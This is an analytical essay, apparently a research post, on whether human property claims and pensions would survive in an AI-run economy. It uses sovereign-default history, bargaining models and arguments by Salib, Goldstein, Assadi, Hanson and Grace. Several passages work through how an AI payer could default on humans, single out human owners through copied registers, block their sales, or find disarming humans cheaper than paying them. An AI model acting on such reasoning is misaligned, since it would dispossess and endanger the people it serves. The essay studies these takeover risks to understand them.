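The payer might not lose all of its human trade, either. Workers provide work in exchange for wages, but shareholders give nothing back for a dividend that year, so the payer could stop the dividends and keep paying the wages. People who own no shares would have little reason to join a boycott, and people who lost their dividends would need wages more. If only a fifth of the trade stopped, the payer would lose about 6 a year.

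Much of Salib and Goldstein's reply, however, depends on the losses that taking by force can cause. They imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent on average from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore such losses, since it would need to win quickly, lose little in the fighting, and leave humans no time to destroy what it wanted.

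By their reasoning, even much weaker humans would have some protection. If the war still destroyed 20 percent of all resources and humans had a 6.25 percent chance of winning, fighting would get them 5 percent of all resources on average, about the share of output that their claims cost in the running example. A payer that believed humans would fight would rather pay the 5 percent than go to war. But it could stop sending dividends without attacking anyone, and humans would then have to decide whether to start a war that they would almost certainly lose.

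Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. In the interview, Salib said the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources but prefers to buy them.

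These examples support the idea that trade discourages violence between groups that need each other. They are weaker evidence of how a payer would act if it could replace its trading partners with machines. An army that seized Guatemala's coffee farms would still need people to pick the coffee, and the Guatemalans already there would be the obvious choice.

Salib and Goldstein accept that once AIs are powerful enough, trade gives them no reason to spare humans. Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property to keep their own property safe, and this argument does not depend on human labor having any value.

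### What might AIs still want from humans?

AIs might value some services because a human performs them. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing could come to prefer that humans do certain tasks. Cheaper machines would not reduce this demand, so it could outlast demand for every other kind of human work. It would end if later AIs lacked this preference, and a few thousand workers might be enough to meet it. The AIs would pay those workers, and pensioners would benefit only if the workers refused to work until the AIs honored pensions too.

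Land and other natural resources could also be worth buying. An AI that can use a site better than its human owner will offer a price that benefits both. But as the article acknowledges, this reason to cooperate lasts only until the AI owns the resources. Leasing would spread the gain over time. If a site were worth 80 a year to the AI and the rent were 30, the AI would gain 50 a year. If it could occupy the land without paying, it would keep the full 80. The lease would therefore protect human claims only as long as humans could keep a non-paying AI off the land.

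Legal consent may be the most valuable of these at first. As long as AIs can't legally own property, an AI that wants to control assets lawfully needs a person or a company to hold them. In many cases, one person's signature would do as well as another's, so competition would keep the fee low. Existing shareholders would be in a stronger position if the law required their consent to a merger or a sale. Their consent would be worth something as long as courts and banks refused to recognize a deal without it, but AIs could drop the requirement if they ran the courts.

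## What could human creditors seize or withhold?

Even if a debtor wants no new loans or trade, a creditor can sometimes collect by taking something the debtor already uses or blocking access to it. Lenders often arrange this in advance by asking for collateral.

Suppose a workshop borrows against a machine that brings in 10 a year and that the lender could sell for 60. If the workshop defaults and the lender takes the machine, the workshop loses income worth 200 at 5 percent interest, so it has reason to repay anything up to 200. In this example, collateral works more because the borrower would lose its income than because the lender could sell it, but both reasons depend on the lender being able to take the machine.

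Creditors of a state usually can't, because so little of its property is within their reach.

### Blocking Argentina's payments

In 2001 Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt, the largest sovereign default up to then. *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016) describes what followed. In 2005 and 2010, Argentina offered new bonds in exchange for the old ones. Holders of about 93 percent of the debt accepted, even though they lost about 73 percent, roughly twice the usual loss. The rest, known as holdouts, kept bonds with a face value of about $6 billion, and many sued.

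For years the holdouts tried to seize Argentine assets and got nothing. In October 2012 they persuaded a court in Ghana to impound an Argentine navy training ship, the *Libertad*. According to *Argentina regains access to international finance markets after debt settlement*, a tribunal set up under the UN Law of the Sea Convention eventually allowed the ship to leave.

The holdouts did better by going after payments. Argentina had promised to rank the old bonds at least equally with its other foreign debt, and a federal court in New York found that it broke this promise by paying the new bondholders while paying the holdouts nothing. The court ordered Argentina to pay the holdouts in full whenever it paid the new bondholders, and applied the order to the banks and other intermediaries that passed the money on. As Cruces and Samples point out, the court expected the intermediaries to comply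 even though it expected Argentina to defy the order. The order took effect in 2014, after the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent the money for its new bonds, but the intermediaries could not deliver it, so the country defaulted again.

The injunctions also shut Argentina out of international credit markets, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update* (2016). A new government decided to settle, and on February 29, 2016, it reached a $4.653 billion agreement in principle with the main holdouts, according to Fortune's *Argentina Has Finally Settled Its 14-Year Debt Battle* (2016). In April it sold $16 billion of new bonds to fund this and other settlements, Jones Day reported. Investors then received more than $6 billion, and the judge lifted the injunction (VOA covered the hearing).

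The holdouts won without seizing anything of value. A court order let them block a payment channel that Argentina needed because it wanted to pay its other bondholders and borrow again. A debtor that wanted to do neither could have ignored the order, and so could an AI that paid other AIs through banks outside the reach of human courts.

### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about €260 billion of Russian assets. According to Meduza (2026), about €190 billion of this was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors and records who owns them. In December 2025 the EU agreed to keep the assets frozen indefinitely.

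Russia still has legal title to the frozen assets, and its own courts have backed its claim. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank 18.17 trillion rubles, about €200 billion. An appeals court left the order in force in July (Meduza's *Moscow appeals court upholds 18.17-trillion-ruble order against Euroclear*, 2026). After the first ruling, Euroclear said the assets would stay frozen.

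By the end of September, Euroclear held €204 billion in sanctioned Russian assets, which had earned €3.6 billion in interest since January. Most of the interest goes to support Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts the total transferred since July 2024 at €8 billion. But Euroclear also set aside €162 million this year for claims in Russian courts, presumably because Russia can reach some property that Euroclear or its clients hold there.

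For years, Argentina's holdout creditors had valid claims but controlled nothing Argentina needed. Russia owns its frozen reserves but can't spend them. In both cases, the outcome depended on who controlled the asset, not who had title to it. A register listing humans as the owners of a data center would therefore protect their claims only if someone who still took instructions from humans could keep the AIs out.

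Using this kind of control can deter investors. The EU has so far taken only the income from Russia's reserves, and senior officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the reserves themselves is the least desired option for funding Ukraine. In mid-November, Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026) reported Euroclear's warning that talk of using the assets was making international investors doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law. Investors who fear a freeze can move their money elsewhere, and an AI payer that planned to default could do the same before it stopped paying.

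### Bargaining over a data center

Even creditors who can seize an asset may not know how to run it. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) studies an entrepreneur who borrows to buy equipment and can walk away at any time. The lender can take the equipment but can't force the entrepreneur to work. Because the two sides can renegotiate, the entrepreneur will never pay more than the lender could get by seizing the equipment and bargaining again.

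Suppose a data center earns 100 a year under its AI operators. If human creditors seize it and run it themselves, it earns 20, and the operators earn nothing without it. Cooperation is therefore worth 80 a year more than seizure, and the division of that 80 depends on how the two sides bargain.

If the operators can make a final offer, they will offer slightly more than 20, because the creditors would get only 20 on their own. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the creditors can keep running the center during the dispute, the creditors receive 60, which is their 20 plus half of the 80.

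Hart and Moore assume that the center would stand idle while the two sides argued. The creditors could take their 20 only by ending the talks for good, so the 20 would not help them hold out for a better deal. The two sides would then split the whole 100 equally, unless the creditors could get more than 50 by walking away.

Now suppose that a rival AI would run the seized center just as well for a fee of 10. The creditors could keep 90 without the original operators. Hart and Moore allow for this: their value for seized equipment can include what it earns under a new manager, after paying the manager's wages. The creditors' yearly income under each assumption would be:

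| What creditors can do with the seized center | Operators make a final offer | Hart and Moore's bargaining | Equal split of the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Only keep it shut** | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Run it themselves for 20** | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| **Hire a rival and keep 90** | 90 | 90 | 95 |

Creditors who can only deny an AI operator access to the collateral may get half the income or nothing, depending on who can hold out. If a rival operator is available, they get at least 90 under all three assumptions. The collateral is valuable because AI operators compete for it, and owning it without that competition may bring in very little.

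The original operators would have a strong reason to prevent this competition. In the final-offer case, a rival's arrival cuts their income from 80 to 10, so they would pay up to 70 a year to keep rivals away. A rival would earn at most 10 from taking the job, so the operators could pay several rivals to refuse it. If one AI ran the whole economy, or all AIs acted as a group, there would be no independent rival to hire. Copying the operator would probably not help either, since a copy with the same goals would likely drive the same bargain.

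A rival that took over could also stop paying, so the creditors would need to be able to remove it too and have another operator ready to replace it.

Hart and Moore also assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the equipment, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI. If the operators could earn 70 at another site, cooperating at the original center would add only 10 to the 20 and 70 that the creditors and operators could get separately. Splitting that 10 equally would leave the creditors with 25 instead of 60. The operators could pay for the new site from their past earnings, which creditors in the model can't seize.

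Equipment also wears out. In the model, a borrower's debt can never exceed what the lender could still get from the equipment, and Hart and Moore note that this fits bankers' advice to make long loans only against durable collateral. Suppose the data center's machines last five years and creditors could get 90 a year from them. Ignoring interest, the machines could back a debt of 450 when new, but only 90 by the start of their last year. Someone who expects a pension in 40 years would need humans to keep control of every later generation of machines.

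### What could humans lock AIs out of?

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI training environments. In his conversation with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he suggests that humans could own land, the companies that make AIs, and businesses that supply data and computing power. But AIs would operate most of these assets in an AI-run economy, so humans would have leverage only where they could exclude or replace those AIs.

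The cost of finding a substitute would limit that leverage. In the running example, the human claims cost the payer 50 a year, equivalent to a single payment of 1,000. If humans threatened to withhold an input the payer needs, and a replacement cost 1,500 to build, the payer would rather keep paying. If the replacement cost only 800, the payer would build it and default, unless humans accepted 40 a year or less. Cheaper construction would therefore weaken human claims even if the input stayed just as useful.

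**Land.** Whoever governs a territory controls its land. AIs couldn't make land, but they could choose among many sites for a data center, so the owner of any one site couldn't charge much more than the owners of others. Human governments would have more leverage if they acted together. They would lose it if AIs could take the land by force without unacceptable losses.

**Energy.** Grid operators can cut off electricity, and fuel suppliers can stop many power stations by withholding fuel. A cutoff would do immediate damage, so energy is probably one of the strongest forms of leverage early on. But AIs could build their own power stations, and would have good reason to even if they never planned to default, because a human dispute or an ordinary power failure could interrupt their work.

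**Chip plants.** TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Chip plants are probably the hardest physical asset to replace, because they depend on specialized suppliers in many countries. Governments can also restrict exports of chips and lithography machines. But a chip embargo would take a long time to have much effect, because existing chips would keep working. If they lasted five years, the payer would have about that long to build its own plants or wait for humans to give in, and humans would have no income during that time.

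Human officials and depositories such as Euroclear keep the legal registries of ownership and decide which transfers to record. AIs could quickly copy the records and keep their own version, so a registry's power depends on banks, courts and buyers treating the human version as the real one. Euroclear can withhold Russia's assets because the institutions it deals with follow EU law. If most trade took place between AIs that used another register, an entry in the human one would be worth little.

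**Property in places that humans still govern.** AIs might run some countries while humans ran others. A human government could then freeze AI-owned bank deposits, factories and data centers inside its borders, much as the EU froze Russia's reserves. This is the most promising candidate, because the police, courts and banks there would answer to humans. But the AIs would choose how much property to keep there. They would have a reason to keep some as long as they profited from doing business with the people there, and they could move deposits out much faster than factories.

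Even strong leverage might protect only the people who held it. A government that controlled a chip plant could bargain for its own citizens' pensions and leave foreigners unpaid. A private power company could settle for a higher electricity price. Argentina's holdouts likewise pursued their own claims. Cruces and Samples estimate that the 2005 offer was eventually worth about half as much as the claims of holdouts who had won judgments in 2008. To protect human claims in general, whoever controlled such an asset would have to withhold it on behalf of people who could offer nothing in return.

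### Threatening to destroy assets

Human creditors who couldn't seize AIs' property might threaten to destroy it. Assadi told Filan that weaker groups can often do serious damage to stronger ones, as insurgencies show, and that humans might be able to destroy some of what AIs wanted even if they were sure to lose. He had no firm view on how much this would protect humans. Filan added that humans could do more damage as the AIs' property became more valuable, but that AIs might also become much better at guarding it.

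Suppose humans threaten to destroy assets worth 2,000 to the payer, and paying human claims forever would cost it the equivalent of 1,000. The payer would give in if it thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that humans would carry out the threat. If better protection cut the possible damage to 800, the payer would refuse even if it were certain they would carry it out.

The payer has good reason to doubt the threat to destroy its assets. Once it has refused to pay, destroying them brings the creditors no income, may provoke retaliation, and eliminates property that might have backed a later settlement. A threat of seizure is more believable because creditors gain from carrying it out. In the data center example, they would get 20 a year by taking the center and nothing by wrecking it.

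People sometimes take revenge even when it badly harms them, so the payer could not dismiss the threat completely. Humans might also make the threat more believable by threatening a series of small losses, each of which they could inflict without much harm to themselves. But after the first attack, the payer could protect what they had targeted, and it would learn how far they were willing to go.

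Filan and Assadi also discussed a case in which stronger AIs try to take the property of weaker ones. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might destroy themselves along with their data center, leaving nothing to steal. He thought computers would be easier to ruin than land. Filan replied that as computers became more valuable, their owners would protect them better, and Assadi agreed that the question was open.

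AIs that expected to lose everything could make a more believable threat than human pensioners could, because they would lose nothing more by carrying it out. Pensioners whose payments stopped would still have their lives, homes and perhaps some other income to lose. If the payer kept paying them a little, they would have more to lose, and their threat would be even less believable.

A believable threat could put humans in danger. Assadi told Filan that his case for AIs sparing human property would be much weaker if humans were killing AIs, and that he was "not at all optimistic" about what would happen to humans then. A payer that believed the threat might also decide that disarming humans was cheaper than paying them.

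## Would a default on humans also hit AI holders of the same assets?

Humans wouldn't have to make threats if refusing to pay them would automatically hurt AIs too, which could happen if AIs owned the same bonds and shares. A government faces a similar problem when its own banks and pension funds hold the debt it would like to repudiate.

### When a government's own banks hold its bonds

*Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions* (Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi, 2014) models a country whose banks keep government bonds as a reserve for later lending. If the government defaults, the country keeps the money it owed to foreigners. But its banks lose their reserves, so they lend less, and investment and output fall. The damage grows with the amount banks borrow. If a bank can borrow 4 for every 1 of its own money, a loss of 10 on its bonds cuts its lending by 50.

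The three economists tested this on data from 46 countries between 1980 and 2005. After a default, the yearly change in private credit was 2.5 percent of GDP lower, even after they allowed for earlier banking crises, slow growth and investors' fears of default. Where banks' bondholdings were one standard deviation higher, the shortfall was larger by another 2.5 percent of GDP. This second estimate relies on only 22 defaults and is barely significant, and Gennaioli and colleagues make no strong claim that default caused either decline. Their follow-up, *Banks, Government Bonds, and Default* (2014), covers more than 20,000 banks and 20 defaults. In that sample, banks with more government bonds lent less during a default, mostly because of bonds they had bought in earlier years.

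Losses of this size would probably not protect human claims. In the running example, the two estimates together imply that credit would fall by 50, or 5 percent of output, which is what human claims cost the payer in a single year. Even if each unit of lost credit reduced output by one unit, a single loss of 50 would be equivalent to a permanent loss of 2.5 a year at 5 percent interest. If the loss recurred every year for a decade, it would be equivalent to a permanent loss of about 19 a year.

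The estimates also suggest that default may increase private credit where banks hold few government bonds and creditors have weak legal rights, presumably because more money stays in the country. AIs that held few of the same assets as humans might likewise gain from a default.

This holds only if the payer has to treat every holder alike. A payer that could refuse humans and keep paying AIs would avoid most of the damage.

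### Selling to someone the government will pay

Broner, Martin and Ventura (2010) explain in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* why treating holders differently may be hard. They imagine a government that is willing to see its own citizens paid but not foreigners, who have no way to punish it.

Suppose a foreigner holds a bond that promises 100. Shortly before the due date, she expects the government to pay her nothing, so she will sell at any price. A citizen who buys the bond for 70 can collect 100, so another citizen will offer 80, and competition pushes the price up to 100. By the due date, citizens hold all the bonds. A default would now move money between citizens without making the country any richer, so the government pays. Foreigners who foresee this will lend in the first place.

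The citizens would do better as a group if they all refused to buy the foreigners' bonds. The bonds would then be worthless, and the money would stay in the country. But any one citizen could buy bonds for almost nothing and redeem them in full, so the citizens face a prisoner's dilemma, which benefits the foreigners.

The argument holds only if buyers expect payment. If everyone thinks the government will default even on its own citizens, nobody will buy the bonds and foreigners won't lend. Broner and colleagues show that this outcome disappears if the government has even a slight preference for enforcing contracts and nobody's behavior depends on the government's past record.

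There is some evidence of such sales. Trading in emerging markets rises during crises, although Broner and colleagues had no data on the buyers' and sellers' nationalities. Banks' exposure to government bonds also rises during defaults, according to the follow-up by Gennaioli and colleagues. This fits the theory, but banks may also buy because their government pressures them to.

### When humans hold 60 and AIs hold 40

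Suppose bonds worth 100 are about to fall due. Humans hold 60 of them and AIs hold 40, and the payer wants to pay only the AIs. If nobody can trade, it pays 40 and keeps 60. If trading is open and the AIs compete to buy, humans sell their bonds for 60. The AIs then hold all 100, and the payer can no longer hurt humans by defaulting.

For this to work, four things have to be true:

- **The market stays open until humans have sold.** Any fees also reduce what they receive.
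- **Independent AIs have enough money to buy.** If they have only 45 to spend, humans get 75 cents for each unit of debt.
- **The payer can't cancel bonds that AIs bought from humans.** If buyers see a 50 percent chance of this, they will pay at most half price, assuming they don't mind risk.
- **The payer cares about the AIs that end up with the bonds.** It need not care about all AIs, as long as those it does care about can buy.

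If independent buyers were short of money, the payer might buy some of the bonds itself. Suppose the independent AIs had only 15 to spend. On their own, they would buy all 60 of the human-held bonds at 25 cents each, and the payer would owe them the full 60. The payer would do better to compete with them, which would raise the price to 50 cents by Broner and colleagues' formula. It would spend 15 on half the bonds and later redeem the other half for 30, a total of 45 instead of 60. Humans would receive 30.

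This competition disappears if one AI controls every possible buyer. It would gain nothing by buying bonds that it could refuse to redeem, so the price would be zero. A coalition of AIs could also push the price to zero if it could stop its members from buying.

Even a successful sale might not protect humans for long. A foreign creditor who sells a bond can take the proceeds home, but humans would still live in the AI-run economy. If they deposited their 60 in a bank that the payer controlled, the payer could default on them a second time. They would be safe only if they quickly spent the money on things the payer wouldn't take, such as food, or moved it to a place that humans still governed.

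### Can the payer stop the sale?

Broner and colleagues point out that a government wants an open market when it borrows and a closed one when it has to repay. It may also try to discourage buyers by announcing a default before trading starts.

In their model, announcing a default on foreigners alone achieves nothing, because the foreigners sell to citizens as before, so the government has to announce a default on everyone. This would also cancel debts between citizens, who may depend on them when some have a good year and others a bad one. The government will therefore pay if protecting these debts matters more to it than keeping the foreigners' money. Long-term bonds can also help creditors, who may be able to sell them before the government can commit to defaulting.

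Digital ownership records would give an AI payer a way around this. It could copy the register without warning and later pay only the AIs listed in that copy. Humans who tried to sell after the copy was made would find no buyers, because the new owners would have no right to payment. Companies already pay dividends by a similar rule, to whoever was on the register on a set date.

The payer could also halt trading, but a government that stops citizens from sending money abroad to buy back debt may also stop them from paying for imports. Broner and colleagues find that a government that can't tell these payments apart may leave the market open. An AI payer with a complete record of transactions could block sales by humans and leave trade between AIs untouched. The 2022 freeze on Russia's reserves also targeted a particular owner, while other investors kept trading the same kinds of securities.

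Of the four conditions, having AI buyers with money looks the easiest to meet, at least for one year's payments. AIs could probably pay 50 in an economy that produces 1,000, but they might struggle if humans tried to sell all their claims, worth 1,000, at once. A payer might also plausibly care about other AIs if it depended on their support. But an open market and untraceable sales both depend on who keeps the register, which would probably be the AI payer.

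*Selective Default Expectations*, by Accominotti, Albers and Oosterlinck, compares identical German government bonds that traded in different creditor countries in the 1930s, before and after barriers stopped creditors from selling freely across borders. Once the barriers were in place, investors could price in the risk that Germany would default on some countries' bondholders and not others. This risk accounted for a third of the extra interest on Germany's foreign bonds compared with safe ones. The economists attribute it to differences in the creditor countries' economic power. Humans who had lost most of their economic power would be in the position of a weak creditor country.

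### How governments choose whom not to pay

Governments often default on some debts and keep paying others. *Selective Sovereign Defaults* (Erce and Mallucci, 2018) covers 182 defaults since 1980. About two-thirds involved only bonds under domestic law or only bonds under foreign law.

A later study, *Sovereign defaults at home and abroad* (Erce, Mallucci and Picarelli, 2024), sorted debts by the market where the government had issued them. By that definition, 54 percent of default episodes involved only external debt and 30 percent only domestic debt, so 84 percent were selective. Before the external-only defaults, domestic debt averaged 38 percent of the total, and the governments kept paying it, so the selectivity was not simply a result of having only one kind of debt.

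Where a government issues a bond is a poor guide to who owns it. Of the 67 domestic defaults that Erce and colleagues identified, only 34 also count as domestic in a database that classifies defaults by where the creditors live. The match is much better for external defaults, 92 of 101 of which also count as defaults on foreign creditors. In those 92 cases, some foreigners had evidently not escaped by reselling their bonds, as all of them would have in a perfect market.

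Evidence on whether governments favor their own residents is mixed. Median losses were 36 percent in both domestic and external defaults, although figures for domestic losses are incomplete. Erce and Díaz-Cassou examined ten episodes in *Creditor discrimination during sovereign debt restructurings* and found that some governments treated creditors equally, some discriminated against foreigners, and others against their own residents. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study by Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer as finding no systematic discrimination between residents and foreigners, while Erce and Mallucci cite it as evidence that losses varied widely across types of investors. Both readings can be right if governments often discriminate, but not always against the same group.

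Governments may choose which bonds to default on by type because that is easier than tracing the owners. A bond issued under New York law stays under New York law whoever buys it. An AI payer could do the same if humans and AIs mostly held different assets. For example, if humans owned old government bonds and AIs owned newer ones, the payer could default on the old bonds without checking who held them. Humans would be harder to single out if they held the same assets as AIs.

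### Russia's default on its ruble debt

Russia's 1998 default shows that a government may default even when its own banks hold the same debt as foreigners. That August, Russia stopped paying its short-term ruble bonds, let the ruble fall, and halted some private payments to foreign lenders for 90 days. It had issued the bonds at home, but foreigners had bought many of them, so one database classified the default as external. Erce and colleagues reclassified it as domestic.

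Russian banks had also invested heavily in government bonds. According to Gennaioli and colleagues, the banks' losses on those bonds and the fall of the ruble together set off a financial collapse. The risk of hurting its own banks did not stop Russia from defaulting, perhaps because it was short of money and every option looked bad.

In the settlement that followed, Russia offered residents and foreigners broadly similar packages of cash and new bonds. But it paid foreigners into restricted accounts, so they could not freely convert the money into dollars and take it home. The payment was therefore worth less to foreigners, even though both groups had held the same bonds.

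An AI payer could similarly stop all payments, take a week to separate human holders from AI holders, and then pay the AIs in full with interest for the delay. The disruption to the AIs would last only that week.

Gennaioli and colleagues give two reasons why governments find it hard to compensate their own banks in this way. A government in default has trouble raising money, and other bondholders can sell their bonds to the banks before it pays the compensation. Neither would be much of an obstacle to an AI payer that had kept 100 and needed only 40 to compensate AI holders, as long as it based the payments on a list of owners from before the sales.

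### Would shared funds protect humans?

Humans might try to make separation harder by owning assets jointly with AIs. An index fund, for example, buys all the shares or bonds on a published list, and each investor owns a slice of the whole. If the payer refuses to pay the fund, its human and AI investors all lose money.

Suppose such a fund is due 100, of which 60 would go to humans and 40 to AIs. If the payer withholds all of it, the AI-run economy gains the 60 that would have gone to humans. The other 40 merely moves from one set of AIs to another. But AIs that had counted on the money may have to cancel projects or break contracts. To deter the payer, this damage would have to come to at least 60, or 1.5 for every unit that AIs didn't receive. The damage needed would be much smaller if humans owned less of the fund:

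| Human share of the fund | AI share | Damage needed per unit withheld from AIs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.05 |

Humans owed 60 would therefore be safer owning 5 percent of twelve such funds than 60 percent of one. With twelve funds, the payer could avoid paying them only by also withholding 1,140 from AIs. This favors spreading human savings thinly across everything AIs own, particularly the assets AIs would find hardest to do without. Spreading savings this thinly would be difficult if humans still owned most of the economy, because AIs would own too little for the human share of each asset to be small.

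The table assumes that the payer must pay everyone in the fund or nobody. If it can separate the human investors from the AIs, shared ownership protects the humans only up to the cost of separating them. In the running example, that cost would have to exceed a full year's output to make default unprofitable. Separating the investors in an ordinary index fund would cost far less, because the fund or its brokers know who they are and the payer could order them to stop paying the humans. The AIs could also move their money to a new fund that admitted only AIs.

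Joint ownership of a single company has much the same weakness. Its charter could require equal payments to human and AI shareholders, but someone would have to enforce the rule. Argentina's promise to rank its bonds equally helped the holdouts only because a New York court was willing to block payments to other bondholders. If AIs ran the courts, AI shareholders would want the rule enforced for themselves, but they would gain if the courts didn't enforce it for humans.

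Defaulting only on humans would be harder if nobody knew which owners were human. People and AIs might hold shares through several layers of companies, or through accounts that recorded no names. But an AI payer could still learn a lot from how owners spent their money. An account that regularly pays for groceries and dental work probably belongs to a human, or to an AI buying for one. The payer could also require every owner to register as human or AI before receiving the next payment, and AIs would have little reason to refuse.

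Pooling would therefore raise the cost of singling humans out, but probably by much less than their claims were worth. It would protect humans most against a payer that had to act quickly or had poor records. If the register already recorded whether each owner was human, the payer could separate human owners from AI owners at almost no cost.

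## Would AIs spare human property for fear of being next?

A register that lets a payer single out humans would also let it single out any group of AIs, so some AIs might leave human property alone even if they could easily take it. A successful seizure would show that owners can lose everything when a stronger group wants what they have, and an AI that joined in could be among the next to lose its property. Defenders of this precedent argument think it would protect humans even if AIs wanted nothing from them.

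### Choosing a country to retire to

The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans living among far more capable robots would mostly need the robots to obey the law and respect property. He thought other people were overlooking this. When he asked his students in 2009 what sort of robots they would want in the future, most wanted weak, stupid ones of low status, while experts he met at a workshop cared more that robots should have the right values. Hanson compared humans in such a world to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills left to sell, so they look for friends, low prices and protection from thieves, and they don't usually study surveys of the locals' values. He expected a world with such robots to be so rich that a retirement income would buy a comfortable life.

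Hanson's condition was that robots should keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that humans and robots should live among each other, so that many alliances include both. But he said little about why robots would keep applying the law to humans who could no longer defend themselves.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, offered a reason AIs might spare human property. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Overturning it takes a majority, weighted by power, and recruiting one is risky because anybody you approach may report you. If the plot succeeds anyway, the winners belong to a smaller group that has just seen looting work, so each has more reason to expect it again. For example, if 60 of 100 equally strong agents rob the other 40, then 31 of the 60 can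 rob the remaining 29. An agent that can't tell which side it will be on has a 48 percent chance of losing in the second round, so it may refuse to join the first.

Grace thought this was hard to test on people, because they may spare the weak out of compassion or to look good. She suggested looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought the law usually protected even these groups to some extent, but said she hadn't looked into it extensively.

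Assadi takes the argument furthest in his essay *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026). He thinks AIs would have reason to respect human property even when humans are "pure rentiers", because taking it would weaken property rights in general.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason they don't take Alaskans' property is that everyone would wonder who was next. People would also work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

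Alaska is an easy case for the argument because other Americans would gain so little from taking Alaskans' property. Split among some 340 million people, $1 trillion is about $3,000 each, and American households together own well over $100 trillion. Filan pointed out that Alaskans would also fight back, and that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan. An AI that does important work may not think it is in the same position as a human who produces nothing.

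The argument has four premises. AIs must own property that they want to keep. Every AI, and every group of AIs acting as one, must have reason to fear the rest. AIs must see the seizure of human property as a sign that their own is less safe. And the losses they expect from that reduced safety must outweigh what they would gain from the seizure.

Under current US law, AIs have no property they could fear losing. Assadi wants to let AIs earn wages and hold land, shares and bonds if their goals are stable from one situation to the next. He accepts that a single dominant AI would have no reason to worry about the precedent set by taking human property.

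### What happened under War Communism

Assadi cites War Communism as evidence of the harm insecure property can do. Under this policy, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' produce and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

An economic history by Harrison and Markevich (2012), *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, gives output as a percentage of its 1913 level, within the Soviet Union's later borders:

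| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1921 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Large-scale industry** | 73 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| **Small-scale industry** | 78 | 74 | 49 | 49 |
| **Agriculture** | 80 | 61 | 53 | 45 |
| **National income** | 82 | 50 | 43 | 38 |

Large-scale industry therefore fell by 78 percent between 1917 and 1921, and agriculture by 44 percent. Small workshops did better. The output values in Markevich and Harrison's *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011) imply that industry as a whole fell by about 66 percent, so Assadi's figure of 80 percent is about right for big factories but too high for all industry.

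Russia's civil war could also explain much of the collapse. But as Markevich and Harrison note, half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by 12 percent even in provinces without any fighting, compared with a fifth in provinces with fighting. The two economists think the confiscations and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, although they say the subject still lacks a definitive study.

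The confiscations also spread. According to Harrison and Markevich, the Bolsheviks first targeted aristocratic estates and church property. They nationalized the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry in June. By November 1920 the state had taken over workshops with only one or two workers. In the countryside, officials first accused richer peasants of hoarding grain and later held whole villages responsible for deliveries.

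This supports Assadi's claim that people who let others lose their property may lose their own. But many peasants had taken part in the first confiscation, despite any fear they had of being next. Their communities seized much of the aristocracy's land, and the Bolsheviks gained some loyalty from them as a result.

Assadi's essay also cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it began persecuting Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He, too, learned the lesson after the first victims had lost their rights. AIs would have to learn it earlier to protect humans. They might, since AIs trained on human writing will have read about both cases.

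### Taking from everyone or from one group

Under War Communism, Russian peasants sowed less partly because the government took what they grew. If AIs seized the property of humans who no longer worked, the AIs doing the work would lose nothing, so production would fall only if they began to fear for their own property. War Communism shows how much an economy can lose once its producers have that fear, but not whether seizing the property of people who produce nothing would cause it.

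Governments sometimes protect property selectively. *The Politics of Property Rights*, by Haber, Razo and Maurer, describes such a system in Mexico under Porfirio Díaz, who ruled from 1876 to 1911. Revolutions, coups and civil war followed until 1929, but growth in key sectors continued, as Bates (2004) reports in his review, *On The Politics of Property Rights by Haber, Razo, and Maurer*. Investors there apparently didn't need everyone's property to be safe, as long as they believed the promises made to them. Mexico might still have grown faster if it had protected all owners.

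Assadi argues that socialist systems succeeded only when they allowed stable property rights, and that even the Soviet Union accepted limited ones after War Communism. The new holders could feel fairly secure even though the Soviet Union didn't return the estates taken from the old landlords.

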